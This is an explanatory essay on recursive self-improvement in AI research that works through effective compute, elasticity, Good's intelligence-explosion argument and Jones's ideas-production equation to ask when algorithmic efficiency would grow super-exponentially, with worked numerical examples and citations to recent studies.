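# Super-exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency: when AI research on AI would accelerate itself

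## Effective compute, algorithmic efficiency and elasticity

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of calculation, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. AI systems now do part of that research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models.

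This creates a feedback loop. A better AI system finds ways to train with less compute, so the same chips can produce a still better system, which finds further efficiency gains. If each round of improvement leads to a larger one, progress accelerates even when nobody adds chips or hires researchers. If each round leads to a smaller one, the loop gives a boost that dies away. AI could be extremely useful to researchers in either case, so its usefulness alone doesn't show whether progress will accelerate. That requires comparing the improvement that comes out of each round with the improvement that went in, measured in the same units.

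### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It excludes computation used to try out ideas or to run finished models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese news site IT之家.

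*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, written A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so halving the compute needed doubles A. The idea comes from ordinary computer science, where one sorting method is more efficient than another if it sorts the same list in fewer steps. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) applied it to machine learning and found that later networks matched the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less compute. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues use the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

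OpenAI compared compute to money in a period of changing prices, because a fixed amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. Effective compute, E, corrects for this change by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency, A. Suppose that last year's methods need 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain test score and this year's need half as many, so A has doubled. If a developer also doubles training compute, to 2 × 10²⁴ operations, E quadruples, and the model is as good as one trained with last year's methods on 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

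The practical value of a given increase in E is much less certain. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a guess, which its author calls speculative, for AI systems that already match top human experts. A tenfold increase from better algorithms might yield three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and performing better at its profession by a little over one standard deviation of the human range.

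The multiplication also implicitly assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Some improvements are scale-dependent and save a larger proportion in huge runs.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

Anything that lowers the compute needed for the same performance counts as an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading. *AI software progress*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, includes data quality and training techniques as well as algorithms.

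A change of architecture, the basic design of the network, can bring a large gain at once. According to OpenAI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperformed a design three years older at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. Gains also come from better optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's internal numbers during training, and from better data. Developers improve data by filtering out poor text, changing the mixture of sources, or having existing models write new training material.

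Systems code that keeps the chips busier shortens training and saves money, but it doesn't change the number of operations, so by the strict definition it doesn't increase A. The distinction may matter little. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found that savings in operations accounted for most of the savings in time.

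Data may matter more than all the other factors. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but the two designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the difference and scale-dependent improvements much of the remainder, though he is not sure that even these together would account for the full gain.

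Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is a data gain that needs separate treatment. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not make a higher level possible. It therefore cannot sustain a feedback loop in which each generation of models must surpass the last.

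### How fast efficiency has grown

In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, algorithmic efficiency is usually estimated to grow about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures: an Epoch AI estimate that the compute requirement halves every eight months, "maybe ~4x/year" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress* (2025). These agree less closely than they appear to, because Amodei's figure is a guess and *The Price of Progress* deals with the cost of running models, which need not fall at the same pace as the cost of training them.

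Estimates are higher when they include post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to reason, write code and follow instructions. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold. The tenfold figure is the best guess of Ho at Epoch AI, who gives an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold and warns that his estimate might change from one day to the next.

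At the low end, Gundlach estimates only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, suggests the rate may be about 60-fold. The gap arises partly because Gundlach's figure excludes gains from better data. The sixtyfold figure also tracks the least compute yet used to reach each level of capability, including levels that a stronger model reached long before, where later models can gain a great deal from distillation.

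The rest of the spread comes from the method. Researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly and usually infer it as a residual. They measure how much models have improved, subtract what the growth in training compute would explain, and attribute the remainder to better methods. *The Price of Progress* applies the same logic to the price of a given benchmark score, which has fallen five- to tenfold a year. The paper looks only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on profit margins, then divides by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a decline of about threefold a year.

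A residual includes every error in the other terms. To estimate one for training, a researcher needs each model's release date, training compute and some measure of its capability, and companies mostly keep the compute secret. The simplest technique is to pick a level of capability and plot, over time, the training compute of the models that reached it, but there are often few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that difference would be an improvement of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. Ho, at Epoch AI, gives this result as a reason for caution.

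Fitting a statistical model to many systems at once gives steadier estimates but requires stronger assumptions. Ho's earlier model assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The estimate also depends on the performance target. In an earlier study of image recognition, Epoch AI found that moving from an easy target to a hard one could change the estimated pace about tenfold, because old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target.

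None of this makes slow progress likely. Estimates from methods with different weaknesses mostly show algorithmic efficiency improving several-fold a year, though the evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure.

The older figures may also be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But loss falls with extra compute as well as with better methods, and OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error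 training that is now a large part of what follows pretraining, so it misses progress there.

Even an exact yearly rate of efficiency growth would not show whether the loop speeds up, because the inputs to the search for efficiency gains have been growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently doubled or tripled each year. A threefold gain in A could come from a strong loop, or from a weak one supported by a great many people and chips. Telling the two apart requires measuring how much A responds to a given increase in inputs.

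### Elasticity

That measure is elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input, with other inputs fixed. If the sides of a square grow by 1%, its perimeter also grows by 1%, so the elasticity of perimeter with respect to side length is one. Its area grows by about 2%, so the elasticity of area with respect to side length is two. The elasticity of side length with respect to area is one half.

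In symbols, the elasticity of Y to X is

ε = d log Y / d log X,

which is the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic. If Y is a power of X, say Y = Xᵃ, the curve is a straight line and the elasticity equals a everywhere. For large changes the differences are considerable:

| Elasticity | Output after a 1% rise in the input | Output after a tenfold rise in the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up about 0.5% | 3.2 times as large |
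| 1 | up 1% | 10 times as large |
| 1.5 | up about 1.5% | 32 times as large |

When the elasticity is below one, output grows by a smaller factor than input. When it is exactly one, they grow by the same factor, and when it is above one, output grows by a larger factor.

For the feedback loop, the elasticity ε measures how strongly the algorithmic efficiency available to one generation of AI depends on the effective compute of the generation before it. If a generation has ten times the effective compute of its predecessor and its research makes the next generation's training methods 32 times as efficient as its own, ε is 1.5. If those methods become only 3.2 times as efficient, ε is 0.5. With training compute and the number of human researchers fixed, each round of improvement is bigger than the last if ε is greater than one.

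ε may not stay constant, because most real relations are not exact power laws and their elasticity changes along the curve. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of training it is good at improving until the parts it cannot improve limit overall progress. ε could exceed one for several generations and then drop below it.

### Good's argument and the objection to it

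The idea of a self-accelerating loop is much older than language models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

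I. J. Good was writing about intelligence, which is harder to measure than efficiency. Ord says that recent models built on efficiency describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He treats them as something of a lower bound, since AIs doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". His premise gives a sequence of machines, each better than the one before, but sets no minimum size for the improvements. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on, then every machine designs a better one, but none is ever as much as 22% better than the first.

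Economists would expect steps to shrink like this under diminishing returns, because people find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from farming to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms find something similar when they leave out AI's own contribution to the research. Good's explosion would therefore happen only if that contribution grew fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement.

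## Why an elasticity above one makes growth super-exponential across generations

"Fast enough" has an exact meaning in a model that needs only a few lines of algebra. Training compute stays fixed at an amount C, so every generation of AI trains with the same number of operations and only the methods improve. Generation n has effective compute Eₙ. It looks for better training methods, and its successor trains with whatever it finds. The efficiency of those methods is

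Aₙ₊₁ = k · Eₙ^ε

The constant k stands for everything else that affects the search, such as the number of human researchers and the amount of experimental compute (computation spent on testing ideas). Multiplying this by C gives the successor's effective compute:

Eₙ₊₁ = C · k · Eₙ^ε

Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication and the multiplications into additions:

log Eₙ₊₁ = log(Ck) + ε · log Eₙ

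The same equation holds one generation earlier, with Eₙ on the left and Eₙ₋₁ on the right. Subtracting the earlier equation from the later one removes log(Ck), which is the same in both, and leaves

log Eₙ₊₁ − log Eₙ = ε · (log Eₙ − log Eₙ₋₁)

With base-ten logarithms, each difference measures an increase in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Each generation's increase, measured this way, is ε times the previous generation's.

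### Below one, at one and above one

Suppose the first increase is tenfold. The elasticity then determines all the others.

| ε | First four increases | Total after ten increases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10, 6.3, 4.4 and 3.3 times | about 29,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times each | 10 billion times |
| 1.2 | 10, 15.8, 27.5 and 53 times | about 10²⁶ times |

With ε at 0.8, the increases are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 orders of magnitude, and so on. This series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, so even an endless line of successors would never exceed 100,000 times the original effective compute. Almost half of that total, in orders of magnitude, comes from the first three increases. A 100,000-fold improvement would still be enormous, and people living through the first few generations might well call it an explosion.

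When ε is exactly one, every generation multiplies effective compute by the same factor, so growth is exponential. When ε is above one, the factor itself keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains this threshold using a closely related measure of returns to research. Each round of progress provides more resources than the next round needs if that measure is above one, and fewer if it is below one.

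The 10²⁶ in the table should not be read as a forecast, because a power law that fits a few generations well may fit the tenth very badly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that feedback loops can't accelerate forever. The model also never reaches infinity. Ord shows that even in a more general version, where each step adds some function of the current level, the level stays finite after any finite number of steps, however steep the function. Models can reach infinity at a finite date when time is continuous, with no separate steps, or when each generation takes less and less time.

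Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, state nearly the same condition in terms of an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Growth is explosive if each doubling of the time horizon improves research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. If time horizon is a power of effective compute, E^b, the elasticity is the same under both measures, because raising both sides of the equation for Eₙ₊₁ to the power b gives an equation for time horizon with a new constant and the same ε. If the two are related in some other way, the elasticities can differ.

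Any ε above zero implies a feedback loop, which has caused some confusion over the phrase "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some writers use the phrase for feedback of any strength, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. By the first definition, recursive self-improvement has clearly begun, but ε could still be 0.1 or 1.2.

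When the elasticity is close to one, growth takes several generations to look clearly different from exponential. After a first tenfold increase, an elasticity of 0.95 gives successive increases of 8.9, 8.0 and 7.2 times, and an elasticity of 1.05 gives 11.2, 12.7 and 14.4. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency are so imprecise that an observer could easily mistake either sequence for steady tenfold growth.

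### The fixed point

The constants C and k dropped out of the comparison between one increase and the next, but they still determine whether there is any increase to begin with. Growth stops where a generation's successor has exactly the same effective compute as itself. Setting Eₙ₊₁ and Eₙ both equal to E gives E = Ck · E^ε, and so

E = (Ck)^(1/(1 − ε))

This is the model's fixed point. Each generation's gap from it, in orders of magnitude, is ε times the previous generation's gap. When ε is below one, the gap shrinks whether the generations start above or below the fixed point, so they converge on it. In the example with ε at 0.8, the first generation starts five orders of magnitude below the fixed point, and each successor closes a fifth of the remaining gap.

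When ε is above one, the gap widens instead, and the fixed point becomes a take-off threshold. Take ε = 1.2 and Ck = 0.1, with effective compute counted in multiples of some early model. The threshold is then 10⁵. A generation at 10⁶ produces a successor at 10^6.2, about 1.6 times better, and each later generation improves by a larger factor. A generation at 10⁴ finds methods that would put its successor at 10^3.8, lower than its own level. No developer would adopt them, so effective compute would stay at 10⁴ until something other than the loop raised it.

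An elasticity above one doesn't by itself guarantee growth, so Ord adds what he calls a positivity condition, which requires the improvement to be greater than zero at every level from the starting point upwards. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, find a similar threshold in a model of investment. Even when capital has more than proportional returns, runaway growth requires a large enough starting stock, because below that level depreciation and running costs cancel out what reinvestment adds.

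A system just above the threshold also grows slowly at first. If it starts 26% above the threshold with ε at 1.2, its first increase is under 5%, the next is under 6%, and more than twenty generations pass before a single generation brings a tenfold increase. Small gains today are therefore weak evidence that ε is below one.

Human researchers can get a system past the threshold. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, AI agents contribute nothing until the stock of improvements passes a minimum, and people have to find those first improvements. More chips also help. With ε at 1.2, a tenfold rise in training compute multiplies a system's effective compute by ten and lowers the threshold by five orders of magnitude. Any estimate of the threshold is therefore hard to trust, because a modest error in C or k moves it a very long way.

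### Growing training compute

Real developers do keep adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, roughly half an order of magnitude. If training compute grows by a factor g from each generation to the next, the equation for the increases gains one term:

this increase = log g + ε × last increase

When ε is below one, the increases settle at log g / (1 − ε), so the loop multiplies the log of outside growth by 1/(1 − ε). That factor is 2 when ε is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, and 10 when it is 0.9.

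With half an order of magnitude of hardware growth per generation and ε at 0.8, effective compute eventually grows by 2.5 orders of magnitude per generation, or about 316 times. Hardware directly supplies half an order of magnitude, and better algorithms that improved AI systems helped to find supply the other two. This growth is very fast but doesn't accelerate, and sustaining it requires training compute to keep growing. If training compute stopped growing, the next increases would be 2, 1.6 and 1.28 orders of magnitude, and they would go on shrinking.

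Growth accelerates for several generations before settling at that rate. Suppose AI contributes nothing to research at first, so that effective compute grows only with hardware, 3.2 times per generation. Then AI systems become useful and ε rises to 0.8. Effective compute grows 7.9, 16.6 and 30 times over the next three generations, and the growth factor eventually approaches 316. This looks much like the super-exponential pattern in the table, even though ε stays below one.

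Accelerating progress is therefore not enough to show that the condition holds while chips or staff are still growing. Hiring has the same effect as buying chips, because having more human researchers raises k. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by using a definition of self-sustaining acceleration that holds all such outside inputs fixed, though no company is likely to do so in practice.

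At ε = 1, growth accelerates for as long as the hardware keeps growing. Half an order of magnitude of new hardware per generation produces successive increases of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 orders of magnitude. Once the hardware stops growing, the increases stay constant. The acceleration continues without new hardware only if ε is above one.

### The gain and the level of efficiency

People often describe the condition loosely, saying that a better AI must find a "proportionally larger" improvement. This phrase could mean either of two conditions, one much easier to meet than the other.

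Suppose two AI systems start from the same training code, and the second has ten times the effective compute of the first. The first makes the code 5% more efficient and the second makes it 20% more efficient. The second system's gain is four times as large, but its code is only 14% more efficient than the first system's (1.20/1.05 ≈ 1.14). The next generation trains with that code, so ten times the effective compute produces a successor only 14% better. The elasticity of the efficiency level is log(1.20/1.05) / log 10, or about 0.06.

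Even a gain that rises more than in proportion would not be enough here. If the second system had found a 60% improvement, the gain would have grown twelvefold in response to a tenfold input, and the elasticity of the gain would exceed one. The elasticity of the level would be 0.18. The two are linked by a simple formula:

elasticity of level = gain / (1 + gain) × elasticity of gain

When the gain is 5%, the first factor is about 1/21. The two elasticities are close only when a system raises efficiency to several times its previous level.

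Gains in actual experiments are still small. METR (2026) tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun and found, after careful re-timing, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The second gain is 50% larger than the first, but the resulting levels of efficiency differ by only about 0.5%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, achieved no real improvement. Going from zero to 1% is an infinite proportional increase in the gain, so the elasticity of the gain means little when gains are this small.

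In a feedback loop, a new system starts with every improvement made so far, rather than with its predecessor's old code. Suppose the second system has ten times the effective compute because its training methods were ten times as efficient, and that it then improves those methods by a further 20%. The gains are 5% and 20%, as before, but the levels are now 1.05 and 12, so the elasticity of the level is 1.06. Growth has accelerated from 5% to 20% a generation.

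A stronger system might not still find 20% after its predecessors had taken the easier improvements. If it found only 3%, the elasticity of the level would be slightly below one and growth would be slowing. An experiment that gives every system the same starting code can't settle this on its own, because it measures how much more a stronger system finds from that code but doesn't measure how much harder the search becomes as the methods improve.

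### A temporary spell above one

ε is constant in the model only for convenience. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple example to show how one of their growth spurts would end. Suppose training has two parts that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 1 to 0.55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8 times. Making it ten times cheaper again cuts the total to 0.505, and no further progress on that part can take the overall gain past a factor of two. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improving part equals that part's share of the cost, which falls from 50% to 9% and then to 1%.

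Research can have the same structure. Tadepalli models it as a collection of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. With the degree of substitution he assumes between tasks, unlimited AI labour on half of them would raise research output about sixfold over what the human staff could produce alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. While the share of tasks AI can do stays fixed, extra AI labour adds less as output nears the limit, and ε falls. Each time AI learns to do more of the tasks, the limit rises and ε can recover.

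Cunningham and Shetty picture possible improvements as apples at different heights on a tree, and AI agents as robots that grow taller by eating the apples they pick. If the robots grow a little, they reach a few more apples, which make them grow again. Growth sustains itself only where the apples are dense enough for the second spurt to exceed the first. The elasticity therefore depends on which part of the tree the robots have reached, and a dense cluster of moderately hard improvements could push it above one for a while.

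Suppose ε is 1.2 for the first four increases and then drops to 0.6. Effective compute rises by successive factors of 10, 15.8, 27.5 and 53, as in the table. The next increases are by factors of 11, 4.2 and 2.4, and growth eventually levels off at about 90 million times the starting level. During the first four generations, growth would look the same as if ε were going to stay at 1.2. The model now has two fixed points, a take-off threshold at the bottom of the range and a level at the top where growth stops, and the size of the explosion depends on the distance between them.

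For this reason Tadepalli distinguishes local acceleration, in which the growth rate is currently rising, from a software intelligence explosion, in which it keeps rising as the technology advances. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* similarly gives a probability of about 60% that software progress would accelerate "at least initially" after AI had taken over AI research and produced an initial speed-up, and it estimates the distance to the limits of AI software separately. METR lists several things that could end an acceleration, including shortages of data and computation, but finds the evidence for none of them overwhelming.

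Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the elasticity as a slope over successive stretches of data, which would show how it changes over time. This is more realistic than looking for a single true value, although each stretch contains fewer observations than the full dataset. Even a good estimate from one period describes only the improvements that were within reach at the time. Applying it to later generations requires a separate argument about how many improvements remain and how hard they are to find.

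## The same condition in the economics of research

Economists were asking whether research can sustain its own growth long before AI did any of it. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of a stock of ideas, and several recent models of AI improving AI start from it. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, is rising at a given moment. L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. Time is continuous here, so improvements arrive steadily instead of in one batch per generation.

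The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were one, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. With λ at 0.6, doubling it multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, because some researchers try the same ideas or get in each other's way.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β), which falls as A rises. If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, the growth rate drops by 29% each time efficiency doubles. To keep the growth rate steady, the team would have to become 1.8 times as large with every doubling. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

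With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. Jones argued that progress had stayed steady for centuries because better technology also supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

AI could supply the extra researchers much more directly. Suppose that AI systems can do all the research, and that a developer sets aside a fixed amount of compute, K, to run them. If the systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many, so L = K · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

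dA/dt = δ · (K · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · K^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is exponential if the exponent on A is exactly one and super-exponential if it is higher. The exponent, 1 + λ − β, is above one when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when λ/β is above one. This ratio is r, the returns to research.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by 7% and the next doubling takes about 7% less time. After ten doublings, the growth rate is twice what it was at the start. If β were 0.7, r would be 0.86 and the exponent 0.9, and each doubling would take 7% longer than the one before.

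This has become the usual way to state the condition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the period after AI has fully automated AI research. The paper, whose authors include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, adds that any acceleration would last only as long as r stayed above one.

The argument depends heavily on the step L = K · A, which is open to question. A is the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of running a finished model. The two often improve together, but not necessarily at the same pace. A developer can also use a training gain to build a more capable model that costs just as much to run. It then has better researchers rather than more of them, and the equation has no separate term for quality.

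The assumption that λ is constant is another weak point. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Such companies now employ thousands of people. If λ stayed at 0.6, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress 63 times as fast, but no laboratory has tried to coordinate research on that scale. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* presents limits on parallel research as a challenge to the conventional model. If some research steps must be done in sequence, λ would fall as the workforce grew, and so would r.

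### What r measures

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates returns to research with a toy model in which AI systems only write papers. The model starts with one system, and each system writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. In one version, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two systems write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four systems write in four and a half months. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the last, even though the number of systems keeps growing.

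In the other version, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the model reaches infinity eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the doublings speed up only if each one needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce also doubles each time.

Forethought defines r as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The first version of the toy model has an r of about 0.63 and the second about 1.7. Jones's equation gives the same quantity as λ/β when research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates. For the growth rate δ · L^λ · A^(−β) to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. Dividing one by the other gives

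r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency tripled every year while research effort grew 2.5-fold, r would be log 3 / log 2.5, or 1.2. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the years when people did nearly all the research, without measuring λ or β separately.

The speed of the acceleration depends on λ as well as r. If r is 1.2 and researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, compared with 7% in the earlier example.

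Some papers also use r for the exponent, which makes their values easy to confuse. Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, so the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 has an r of 1.1 in his paper and 1.2 in Forethought's. The threshold is one under both definitions, but away from it the two values can differ widely. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the exponent is only 1.4. With λ = 0.5 and β = 2, the ratio is 0.25 and the exponent is −0.5, a value the ratio can never take. From here on, r means the ratio.

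### How r relates to ε

The elasticity ε compares one generation of AI with the next, whereas Jones's equation has no generations. The two fit together if each generation does research for a fixed time, τ, and then hands over to its successor. Tadepalli shows that Jones's equation makes A^β grow in step with cumulative research, after allowing for duplication. Over one generation this gives

Aₙ₊₁^β = Aₙ^β + βδτ · (K · Aₙ)^λ

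The first term on the right is the stock of methods that generation n inherited, and the second is what it adds.

Now suppose that generation n had been 1% more efficient. The inherited term would be β% larger and the new term λ% larger. If new research makes up a share s of the total, Aₙ₊₁^β rises by (1 − s)β + sλ per cent. Dividing by β gives the percentage rise in Aₙ₊₁ itself. With training compute fixed, 1% more efficiency is also 1% more effective compute, so this percentage is ε:

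ε = (1 − s) + s · r

The elasticity is a weighted average of one and r. It is above one exactly when r is, but it is always closer to one, and how much closer depends on how far apart the generations are. With β at 0.5:

| Improvement from one generation to the next | Share from new research, s | ε if r = 1.2 | ε if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 times | 29% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
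| 10 times | 68% | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 100 times | 90% | 1.18 | 0.82 |

When generations are close together, the successor inherits most of what it uses, so ε is near one whatever the returns to research. An estimate of 1.01 from two closely spaced models could be consistent with quite strong returns, but it would also be very hard to distinguish from 0.99.

The formula also explains why the two models differ so much below the threshold. In the generation model with ε fixed at 0.8 and a first increase of tenfold, effective compute can never exceed 100,000 times its starting level. Jones's equation with r at 0.8 has no such limit, because s shrinks towards zero as the increases get smaller and ε rises back towards one, so growth slows but never stops. With λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months, efficiency passes 100,000 times its starting level after about 15 years, and the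 next doubling takes 19 months.

This is because of the inherited term in Jones's equation. In the generation model, the methods available to a successor depend only on how good its predecessor was, so two equally good generations in a row would find the same methods and progress would stop. In Jones's equation, the second generation starts from everything the first discovered and adds its own work. Any research adds something, so there is no take-off threshold or ceiling.

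Jones's version is closer to how AI companies work, because a new model inherits the training code that its predecessors improved. A ceiling could still exist for a different reason, if ideas run out. Forethought expects r to eventually fall to zero at the physical limits of what a fixed amount of hardware can do.

### Three terms in one loop

The equation L = K · A compresses a chain of causes into one link. Cunningham and colleagues separate the links and ask how strong each one is. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. A 1% rise in efficiency passes through all three links, so their elasticities multiply, and growth in efficiency accelerates without outside help if

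returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first term is r, which already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas because β is in its denominator. In the simple model, the other two terms multiply to one because doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes up all of the research effort.

At real companies, research effort also includes people and experimental compute. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, a 1% increase in any input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Suppose that running AI researchers takes 30% of the research budget, and that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling their number. The last two terms then multiply to 0.3, and even with r at 1.2 the full product is only 0.36. AI's share would have to exceed 83%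 for the product to pass one. Almost no data exist on the real share, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the figures they want AI companies to publish.

The result doesn't depend on the unit used to measure capability, which is helpful because there is no agreed unit. If capability responds twice as strongly to efficiency on one scale as on another, research effort responds half as strongly to capability on that scale, so the product of the two responses is the same. Treating "research effort" as a single quantity is more questionable, because it assumes that human and AI researchers run into the same diminishing returns. If they don't, an r estimated from human research might not apply to AI research.

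Tadepalli argues that a strong link cannot make up for a weak one, at least in the long run, although multiplying the terms suggests that it can. In his model of interdependent research tasks, acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the AI labour that the available chips supply and the ceiling that the remaining human-only tasks place on research output. With the degree of substitution between tasks that he assumes, the second condition requires the human-only share of the work to shrink by more than 24% for each doubling of research.

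Passing only one of the tests isn't enough. If AI becomes more efficient but doesn't learn to do more tasks, the tasks only humans can do still limit research. If it learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the number of automated researchers never grows. The weaker of the two results sets the long-run outcome, however strong the other is. This condition is stricter than one based on the product of the two results, and it seems more plausible where the tasks depend on one another.

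### When capability responds less and less

The condition on the product is about acceleration in algorithmic efficiency, but most people care more about capability. If models were approaching a hard limit on some ability, further gains in efficiency would bring smaller and smaller gains in that ability, so progress in capability could slow down even while efficiency accelerated.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a fourth term to the condition for capability:

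(1/β) × percentage change in the response of capability for each 1% rise in efficiency

If the response is constant, this term is zero. Suppose instead that the response halves with every thousandfold gain in efficiency, a fall of about 0.1% for each 1% rise. With β at 0.5, the extra term is −0.2. If the first three terms multiply to 1.2, the total is one, so capability grows exponentially even though efficiency grows faster than exponentially.

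Cunningham and colleagues think the extra term is probably close to zero, because measured capability has risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. That evidence applies to algorithmic efficiency only if better algorithms and extra compute have the same effect on capability. They may not, since the benefit of some algorithmic improvements depends on scale.

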